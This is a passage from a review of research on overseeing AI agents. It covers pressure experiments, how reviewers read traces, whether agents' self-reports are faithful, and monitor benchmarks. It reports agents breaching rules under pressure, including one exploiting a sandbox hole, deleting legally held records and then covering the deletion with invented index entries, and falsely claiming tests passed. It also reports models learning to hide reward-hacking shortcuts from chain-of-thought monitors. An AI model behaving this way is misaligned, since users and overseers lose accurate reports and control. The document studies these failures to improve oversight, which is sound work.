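A person can also question the agent while it works. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested whether such questioning affects an agent under pressure to finish. Developers often apply this pressure deliberately, because agents that keep trying solve more problems. The pressure becomes dangerous when the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. Lee and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in which an agent was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's documentation called for a public submission. The agent found a security hole in its sandbox and submitted the results publicly.

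Lee and colleagues wrote three tasks that nobody could complete within the rules:

- *Retention:* bring a store of records below its size limit. Even after the agent deletes everything it may delete, the store is still too large, and some of the remaining records are under a legal hold.
- *Release:* put a new version of some software into service. This requires an approval that the release manager hasn't given.
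- *Sharing:* send a partner a list of customers. A privacy policy forbids sharing some of the names.

The safe course in each case was to stop and report the conflict. The researchers pressed the agent to continue by telling it not to leave the task unfinished and sending up to six reminders when it tried to stop. In four of the six conditions, a scripted user also replied whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model did 288 runs, and software checked the final state for violations.

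| Condition | The user's reply | Violations, three open-weight models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | No user | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Pressed to finish | No user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Pressed, silent user | A note that the user hasn't responded | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Pressed, assenting user | "Okay, continue." | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Pressed, trusting user | "I trust you. Keep going." | 65.3% | 6.2% |
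| Pressed, questioning user | Asks if the agent is confident in its last action, and why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Pressure raised violations in all four models. The open-weight models broke rules almost as often with a trusting user as with no user, but much less often with one who asked for reasons. The questioning user needed no expertise because the script approved whatever answer the agent gave, so any benefit must have come from making the agent give reasons for its action. An analyst who can't read database code could ask the same question.

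Lee and colleagues' conclusion that only a questioning user brings violations back to roughly the level without pressure is stronger than their figures support. A silent user reduced violations from 68.8% to 47.2%, and questions reduced them by only another 5.5 points, or eight runs out of 144, which could be chance. One of the three open-weight models did slightly better with the silent user. The conditions with a user also included a pause for approval before the agent's first change to a file or database, which may account for some of the drop. The evidence is clearer that expressing trust made the open-weight models worse.

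The results also depended on the task. In the retention task, the open-weight models broke the rule in 66.7% of runs with the trusting user and 20.8% with the questioning one. In the sharing task, the rate was 33.3% with both. In the release task, the models still broke the rule in 70.8% of runs when the user asked for reasons, so users can't rely on a question to stop a violation.

Some violations would be hard to spot afterwards, because a person who looked only at the final status would see a completed task. One agent deleted records under a legal hold and then added index entries with invented values, so a check that the records were still listed would have passed. Other agents raised the storage limit instead of reducing the amount stored.

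Removing the pressure altogether would have a drawback, because the pressure raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on ten hard optimisation problems. Questions didn't lower solution quality compared with the quieter users. But the scripted user answered after every completed step, and the study didn't count the time this would take a real person.

### Having the agent write its reasons down

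Lee and colleagues therefore tried an easier substitute. They told the agent to keep a file recording what it was doing, why, and what each decision was based on, but nobody read the file during the run.

They tested this on GPT-5.6 Luna and two of the open-weight models. Under pressure and with no user, the violation rate was 51.4% without the file and 35.4% with it. With the questioning user and no file, the same three models had a rate of 25.0%. The file's effect varied widely by model. Luna's rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, the same as under the questioning user, and Gemma's fell from 72.9% to 50.0%. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the file in every run but still broke the rules 54.2% of the time, the same rate as without it.

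The instruction also helped when the user was too trusting, reducing violations in the retention task from 65.6% to 31.2% with the two open-weight models. Since it takes none of the user's time, a developer could reasonably add it to runs that nobody will watch closely, after checking that it works with the model in use.

These rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because all three tasks were impossible by design. A single commercial model is also weak evidence about the strongest agents, especially as 11 of its 13 violations under pressure with no user came from the retention task. The users were scripted, so they never changed their minds. A real person who asks "Why?" may spot a bad reason and stop the run, which would make questions more useful than they were here. But they may also accept a confident answer and watch less closely afterwards.

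## What people catch when they review an agent's steps and results

Someone who leaves an agent running can still read its trace before using the finished result. This review is the last chance to catch a mistake, such as ranking customers by orders when the user wanted a different measure. It works only if the reader can find the mistake among the correct steps.

### Reading the standard trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research, of how people review an agent's steps and results. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a prototype in which the user and the agent write the plan together. Its trace describes each action in text, summarises groups of actions and links to screenshots of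 the browser.

In the first study, participants ran three web tasks at once, since people often do other work while an agent runs. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

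In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

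Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. This can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks like any other price. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and trusted the answer anyway.

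### Three shorter displays

If the trace is too long, a summary might help. In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether an agent's answers to web questions were correct. They used three kinds of summary that the researchers had prepared by hand:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main actions;
- a *citation* summary, which explains the answer in a short text and links its parts to screenshots;
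- a *specification*, which lists the requirements for a correct answer, ticked if the agent met them, and the assumptions the agent made.

A flowchart for the customer report might show "find the sales table, rank the customers, write the report". A specification could include the assumption that "top" means number of orders, which the analyst could reject at once.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
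|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants judged wrong answers most accurately with the specification, but its lead over the flowchart was only six judgements out of 23. Each display also came with different questions, so the specification's may have been easier. Participants took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart. Some found it hard to connect a list of requirements to what the agent had done.

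The main difficulty in designing a trace is that readers can't get through every action, but a summary leaves out the details where many mistakes occur. For example, a summary that lists the step "find the ticket prices" doesn't show whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

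The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, an effect size equal to the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
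| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference in accuracy comes from two judgements out of 48, in which participants using the standard trace rejected right answers.

A study of 12 people can reveal kinds of problems, such as the unnoticed price estimate, but it can't measure an effect precisely. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes the possibility of no change. The increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance and is based on 11 missed answers with each interface.

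The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent wrote in its trace that it had met the requirement, even if this was untrue. A product would have to generate the ticks and assumptions automatically, which could introduce more mistakes. Its list would also omit any assumption the agent failed to identify.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may catch fewer mistakes than these participants did.

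### Which mistakes a display exposes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *From Review to Reuse*. Their system turns a finished run into a graph of connected operations, and reviewers can open each operation to see its inputs and outputs or run it again. Twenty people reviewed runs either with this graph or with only a chat window, which showed a progress checklist and the final output. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

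| What went wrong | Chat only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never went to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the mistake changed its structure, for instance by leaving out a branch. It helped less with the fictional place, because the step that checks a candidate's location looks the same whether the result is right or wrong. In a graph of the customer report, the analyst might notice that no step removes closed accounts, but they would have to open the ranking step to learn that it counts orders.

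Every run in the study contained a mistake, so anything that made participants more suspicious would have raised their scores, and the study couldn't measure how often the graph leads people to reject good work. The chat window also had no detailed trace, so the comparison is better evidence for showing the steps in some form than for drawing them as a graph.

How people reviewed the work also mattered. Participants who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23. One person approved the faulty CV screening because there were three CVs, three rows in the spreadsheet and a candidate marked as a fit. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may have done better for other reasons too.

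People do even better with a visual trace when they know what to look for. In a test described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded coding runs, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They got 95% right with a visual trace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the agent's ordinary logs, taking 100 seconds. But people who were asked about an error already knew there was one. The display also marks failed actions in red, which wouldn't help people notice that an agent had misread "top", because that mistake doesn't cause any action to fail.

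### Silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested what people do when there is no sign of a problem. Each of the 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions had a defect but still passed the checks that participants had to run before handing in the code. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results and left it in the other 43. In 79% of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

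Most of the failures weren't due to a lack of checking:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

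In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a gym member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. A useful test gives a different result if the suspected mistake is present. For the customer report, the analyst could look up a customer that places many small orders. If that customer ranks near the top, the agent probably ranked customers by number of orders.

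People can get better at catching silent defects. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of their checks in the second round led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement. In ordinary work, though, people may never learn which defects they missed.

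Participants also caught more silent defects right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 in that position, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, the rate for people who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round, rather than to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the result is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts.

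### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants were about equally confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 3.5 when they hadn't. Someone deciding whether to check further would therefore do better to consider what they have tested than how sure they feel.

A larger experiment found similar overconfidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short tests of whether a function's result is correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

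Adding a written explanation of the assertion didn't improve people's judgements overall. They judged worse with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with accurate ones, yet the flawed explanations raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. This makes the rise in false confidence at Microsoft more believable, since its ticks and notes also explained the agent's work, sometimes wrongly.

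In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less experienced programmers fixed fewer defects, but their confidence wasn't correspondingly lower.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second Microsoft study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." People who review the process this way check whether the steps would lead to the right answer if each were done correctly. Finding the prices of the aquarium passes, adding them up and comparing the totals is a sound method, but it gives the wrong answer if the agent invented one of the prices.

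Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display seemed to include evidence for it. Five of the 12 participants didn't view every screenshot when several supported the same point, so they could have missed an important detail.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested different explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. High-school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged a model's answers to hard exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. The table covers four of the groups, and its last column is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

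| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The model's own reasoning mainly led people to accept more right answers, which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion well that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion a little better. Of the explanations in the table, only the combined arguments for and against led people to accept fewer wrong answers than no explanation did, by about six judgements in 100. The participants judged single answers rather than long runs, but asking an agent to include the best reasons to doubt its result would be easy to try.

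Explanations can also lead people to give less weight to what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew they had relevant information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The effect is small, but even a short explanation might make an analyst less likely to object when they know something the agent doesn't, such as that a customer has closed its account.

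People may not examine a model's reasoning closely if they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

### The shortcuts developers take

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew that agents make mistakes, and they oversaw them in four ways. Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then worked out a plan with it, sometimes monitored the run, and reviewed the result. They talked most about review and rarely watched in real time, perhaps because they mostly gave agents small tasks.

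Review was difficult because agents produced large amounts of code, which the developers understood less well than their own. When the agent fixed one problem, it might also change something else, so the developers had to review the code again. They relied on four shortcuts, and the experiments suggest where each is likely to fail.

A reviewer may rely on the plan instead of checking the steps the agent took. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can carry out a step of a good plan badly. It also assumes that the agent followed the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) takes up the separate question of whether an agent's account matches its actions.

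Passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct. Every silent defect in the Python experiment passed the required checks, though one developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. Tests written by the agent may also repeat its misreading of the task. If the agent interprets "top" customers as those with the most orders, it will test that the report ranks customers by orders.

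Developers skimmed summaries, lists of functions and sometimes diagrams they had asked the agent to draw. Skimming works well for spotting a missing part, as the graph experiment suggests, but poorly for spotting a wrong value.

Some developers trust an agent's work in areas they don't know well. One released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both may misread an ambiguous request the same way.

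These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so other people may use different shortcuts. Not everyone in the group took these shortcuts on important work. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. The group accepted much lighter review for prototypes, where a missed mistake would do little harm.

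## Whether the visible steps match what the agent did

Even a careful reviewer will reach the wrong conclusion if the record they read doesn't match what the agent did. A run can leave four records, and the agent writes three of them.

| Record | Who writes it | In the customer report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before or during the work | "I'll rank the customers, write the report, then check the totals" |
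| Written reasoning | The agent, as it chooses each step | "Orders are the usual measure of a top customer" |
| Log of tool calls | The harness | The query that sorted customers by number of orders, and the rows it returned |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | "The report is finished and the totals are correct" |

The log is the best evidence of what happened, because the harness records each call as the model makes it. But it doesn't show why the model made each call, and few people will read all of it.

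The log can also be slightly wrong, because it records the command the model wrote, and the software that passes the command to the computer may alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured this on 47,828 real commands. Claude Code's command-line tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Anyone who needs to know exactly what ran should look at the result as well as the command.

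### How much of the work a self-report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares the plan, the log and the self-report in 5,851 real coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls in total. The sessions come from an early release of SWE-chat, and 83% of them used Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any written reasoning, usually in pieces of about 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had saved short summaries of the reasoning.

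Two of their measures are *omission*, the share of logged actions missing from the self-report, and *divergence*, the share of planned steps that the agent did not carry out in the planned order.

Suppose the agent plans to read the table descriptions, rank the customers, write the report and then run a query to check the totals. The log shows ten actions. The agent read four descriptions, ran four queries to rank the customers and wrote two files. The agent then reports, "I ranked the customers, wrote the report and checked the totals." Divergence is 25%, because one of the four planned steps is missing from the log. Omission is 80%, because the agent's report mentions only two of the ten actions. Neither figure shows that the agent's claim to have checked the totals is false.

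In the real sessions, self-reports left out 90.6% of actions on average and referred to about one in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a self-report with four statements. This is not evidence of deception, because a useful summary leaves out most actions, and the analyst doesn't need to hear about every table description.

The scoring also understates how much the reports cover. It matches each statement to at most one action, so a report with four statements can get credit for no more than 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. "I fixed the failing tests" might summarize twenty actions but would count as covering only one.

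A second measure has the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model list the types of action the agent had taken, using only the agent's self-report. These lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a list of four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

Omissions were only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. How much a report leaves out is therefore a weak guide to how the work turned out.

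### Reports that lean towards the plan

Among the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, average divergence was 36%. The true figure may be lower, because a model extracted the plans, and a manual check found that about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the agent's text.

Leaving the plan didn't seem to do any harm, since it did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. That makes sense, because an agent that opens the database and finds two revenue tables ought to change its plan.

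But the self-report may not reflect the change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions in each report with the plan and the log. In the customer example, all three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the report fits the plan better. The report also fitted the plan better in 38.7% of the real sessions, though the median session showed no difference. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to match the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the most divergence, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the work.

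Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The comparison can therefore show a report drifting towards the plan only when the agent has departed from it. It also sorts everything into just six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so a ranking query counts as the same action as a query that checks the totals.

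Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't know why the drift occurs, and they say it isn't evidence of intent. It is still a problem for anyone who reads only the plan and the result, as some developers do. If the plan and the self-report agree, these readers may conclude that the agent did what both describe.

### Statements that the log doesn't support

The study also tried to count false statements, but the measure failed validation. A language model judged whether the log supported the statements that simple matching rules couldn't settle. A person who judged 99 of the same statements rated 36% as supported, while the model rated 67% as supported, and the two agreed on only 56%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion about how often self-reports are false. The person's ratings can't be used to estimate that rate either, because the sample left out statements the rules could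 settle and deliberately included both statements the model had rated as supported and ones it hadn't.

The complaints that Tang and colleagues collected show that agents sometimes report their own work falsely. The cases here suggest what to look for. One agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contains no push.

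About a third of the statements in self-reports described an outcome. To check one, the reader has to find the action that verified it. For "the totals are correct", the analyst would look for a query that compared the totals in the report with the database. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could do this search and mark any outcome that has no verifying action in the log. This would help even without a reliable count of false statements, because the reader would know which statements to check first.

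### Whether written reasoning explains a choice

The log shows that the agent sorted customers by orders, but not why. The agent's written reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), seems to give the reason. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the request affects the answer through what the model writes, and unfaithful if the request affects the answer directly.

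For example, the company's files might include an outdated report that ranks customers by orders. The agent might copy that method but write that it chose orders because they are the usual measure. The explanation is plausible, but the analyst would not learn that the agent took the method from an outdated report.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint, such as "the answer is C", in an exam question. If the model switches to C, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes older models that usually chose the suggested answer, made up a justification and almost never mentioned the hint's influence. Models trained to reason at length do better but still mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to a 2025 result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites.

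Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without an artificial, planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to models that answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. It also found reasoning that left out important parts of a decision without stating anything false. This second kind matters more for long tasks because the person has no false statement to catch.

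A model's written reasoning can affect its actions even when it omits some of their causes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers had small models decide whether to move log files, using pairs of cases that differed only in whether a file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the unlocked case, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

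Whether the visible reasoning is faithful seems to depend on the kind of task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The analyst could therefore put more trust in reasoning that works out the dates of a fiscal quarter, which takes several steps, than in the reason given for a quick choice such as ranking by orders.

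Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. An admission in the reasoning is worth following up, but the absence of one doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

### How training can hide a shortcut

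Silence is especially hard to interpret if training has discouraged the model from mentioning something. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that only works on the tests.

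Open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only admissions would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

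In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. That makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures don't apply directly to Google's products. They do fit the earlier finding in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

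A model may stop mentioning its cheating in its reasoning even if graders see only its final output. In the toy tasks described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated, and the model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. If the same happens in full-scale training, a developer who rewards reassuring self-reports could also lose the evidence of cheating in the reasoning.

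Such accidents have also affected released models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders could see the reasoning during part of the training of several OpenAI models and in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models. In its tests, OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but points out that a general test could miss a model that had learned to leave out one rare kind of remark, such as a mention of a goal its developers would object to.

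New model designs could weaken the record in another way. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a September 2026 news report that OpenAI is using recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats some of its internal processing before it writes the next word. The model can then do more of its work without that work appearing in the text. The news report said this had not been a problem in practice with GPT-6 Astra.

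### Pointing people to the decisions that matter

The log is reliable but too long to read, so software could search it for the few decisions a person should check and show the evidence for each. For the customer report, it might display this message with a link to the query: "The agent ranked customers by number of orders. Ranking by revenue could change the list. Which do you want?"

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples.

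| Test set | How the researchers built it | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted four or five important requirements from the detailed description of a finished program | Choices in the code that the description no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | Kept the description and made five small changes to the program's behaviour | Where the code departs from the description |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut a real SWE-chat session just before the developer objected to something | The decision behind the objection, and the evidence for it |

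One deleted requirement in SpecGAP was about how to score unanswered questions, and the scoring method can reverse a ranking of AI models. In SilentSwap, every change had to pass the program's existing tests and fail a new test written for the changed behaviour. Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers in each set.

Only FeedbackTrace contains an agent's actual run. Its answers come from decisions that developers noticed and objected to, so it can't test whether a monitor would find mistakes that people miss.

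### A graph of what the agent did

A monitor can read the raw record, but the evidence for one decision may lie in a user's message, a command and a result many pages apart. Sun and colleagues therefore arrange the record into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software with fixed rules builds the graph, without a language model:

1. It cuts the record into small pieces of evidence and gives each one an identifier and a link to its source.
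2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. For an agent's run, a behaviour consists of a demand, the actions that followed and the response. For a program's code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
3. It collects related behaviours into larger groups, such as everything done for one task, and draws arrows between groups that the record explicitly connects.
4. It lays out the relevant parts for the monitor, with the current task separate from earlier ones.

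In the customer report, the request for "top customers", the query that counts orders and the agent's message about the ranking would form one behaviour. A language model acting as the monitor then reads the graph and judges which decisions the user should verify. Building the graph by fixed rules helps oversight because no other model summarises the evidence, and possibly distorts it, before the monitor sees it.

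Eight models served as monitors, with and without the graph. The averages below come from their individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor did | Raw record, average | Graph, average | Graph, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identified the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: located the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| SilentSwap: explained the change correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
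| FeedbackTrace: named the decision the developer objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cited at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The graph helped monitors find the right code much more than it helped them understand what had changed. Even the best monitors missed many decisions. In FeedbackTrace, the best model's answers matched the reference only about halfway, even though the prompt specified that every example contained a decision worth checking.

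Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models and found that most occurred after the monitor had seen the relevant evidence. In FeedbackTrace, all of them did. Better search would therefore fix only a minority of the failures, and fixing the rest would require better judgement. All eight models ran with extended reasoning off or set to low, so they could probably do better with more reasoning.

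Monitors did worse on longer records. Averaged over three models, monitors reading the raw record cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace examples and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by 11 points, which is encouraging because long runs are the ones people are least able to check themselves.

### False alarms and five case examples

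A monitor that flags everything would bring back approval fatigue. Sun and colleagues tested three of the models on 50 FeedbackTrace examples that warranted an alert and 50 new ones that didn't. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the examples that warranted an alert but also 84% of those that didn't, so its alerts did little to distinguish them. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16% with the graph, compared with 46% and 36% without it.

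Even the selective monitor could be tiresome to use. If one run in ten contained a decision the person should check, GLM-5.3 would raise about 5 useful alerts and 14 needless ones in 100 runs, so roughly three in four alerts would waste the person's time. It would also miss nearly half of the decisions that mattered.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review system for Codex and tried the system on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, a change to a classifier seemed to raise its accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. The agent recommended the change when it worked without the review, but with the review it found that 8 of the 80 added training examples came from the test data, told the user and kept the original version.

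Another case resembles the unsupported statements in the self-report study. The agent's checks of an online service passed, but they used a saved response and never contacted the service. Without the review, the agent reported that the check had succeeded, but with the review it said that it had not verified the live connection.

The agent ran each task only once with the review and once without it, so chance could account for some of the differences. The review system also included reminders and checklists, which might have helped even without the graph. In one of the five cases, where the agent had to choose whether to favour accuracy or recall, the agent without the review disclosed its choice in the final response, but only after acting on it.

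These cases are the only evidence that the graph helps the person in charge, and they mostly show an agent correcting its own work. In the scored tests, language models read the graph. Nobody has yet measured whether an analyst with such a list of decisions would catch more mistakes than one with the log and the self-report.

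## When a supervised agent does better than an unsupervised one

A person can answer an agent's questions, approve its plan and read its trace, and still end up with a result no better than the agent would have produced alone. To find out whether supervision helps, researchers have to compare the finished work with and without the person and weigh any improvement against the time the person spent, but few studies do both.

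### People and agents working together

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a workspace where a person and an agent can both act or message each other at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people used it to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. They then compared the joint result with one an agent had produced alone from the opening request.

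| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.8 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.1 |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.1 |

People may well prefer work they helped make, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of collaboration. The study also didn't report how long people spent or what they could have done without the agent. The order makes sense, though. A good trip depends heavily on the traveller's tastes, which the opening request may not mention. People writing about research had strong views on how to organise the papers, and they often had to direct the agent step by step.

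Working with a simulated user sometimes prevented the agent from finishing within the 30-step limit. The GPT-4o agent with the best collaborative design delivered a trip plan in 73.5% of cases, compared with 87.3% when it worked alone. The published quality scores cover only delivered work. If unfinished work counts as zero, this design beat the solo agent in only five of the 12 combinations of model and task. The real participants finished every task, partly because they made sure of it themselves, which is part of the work of supervision.

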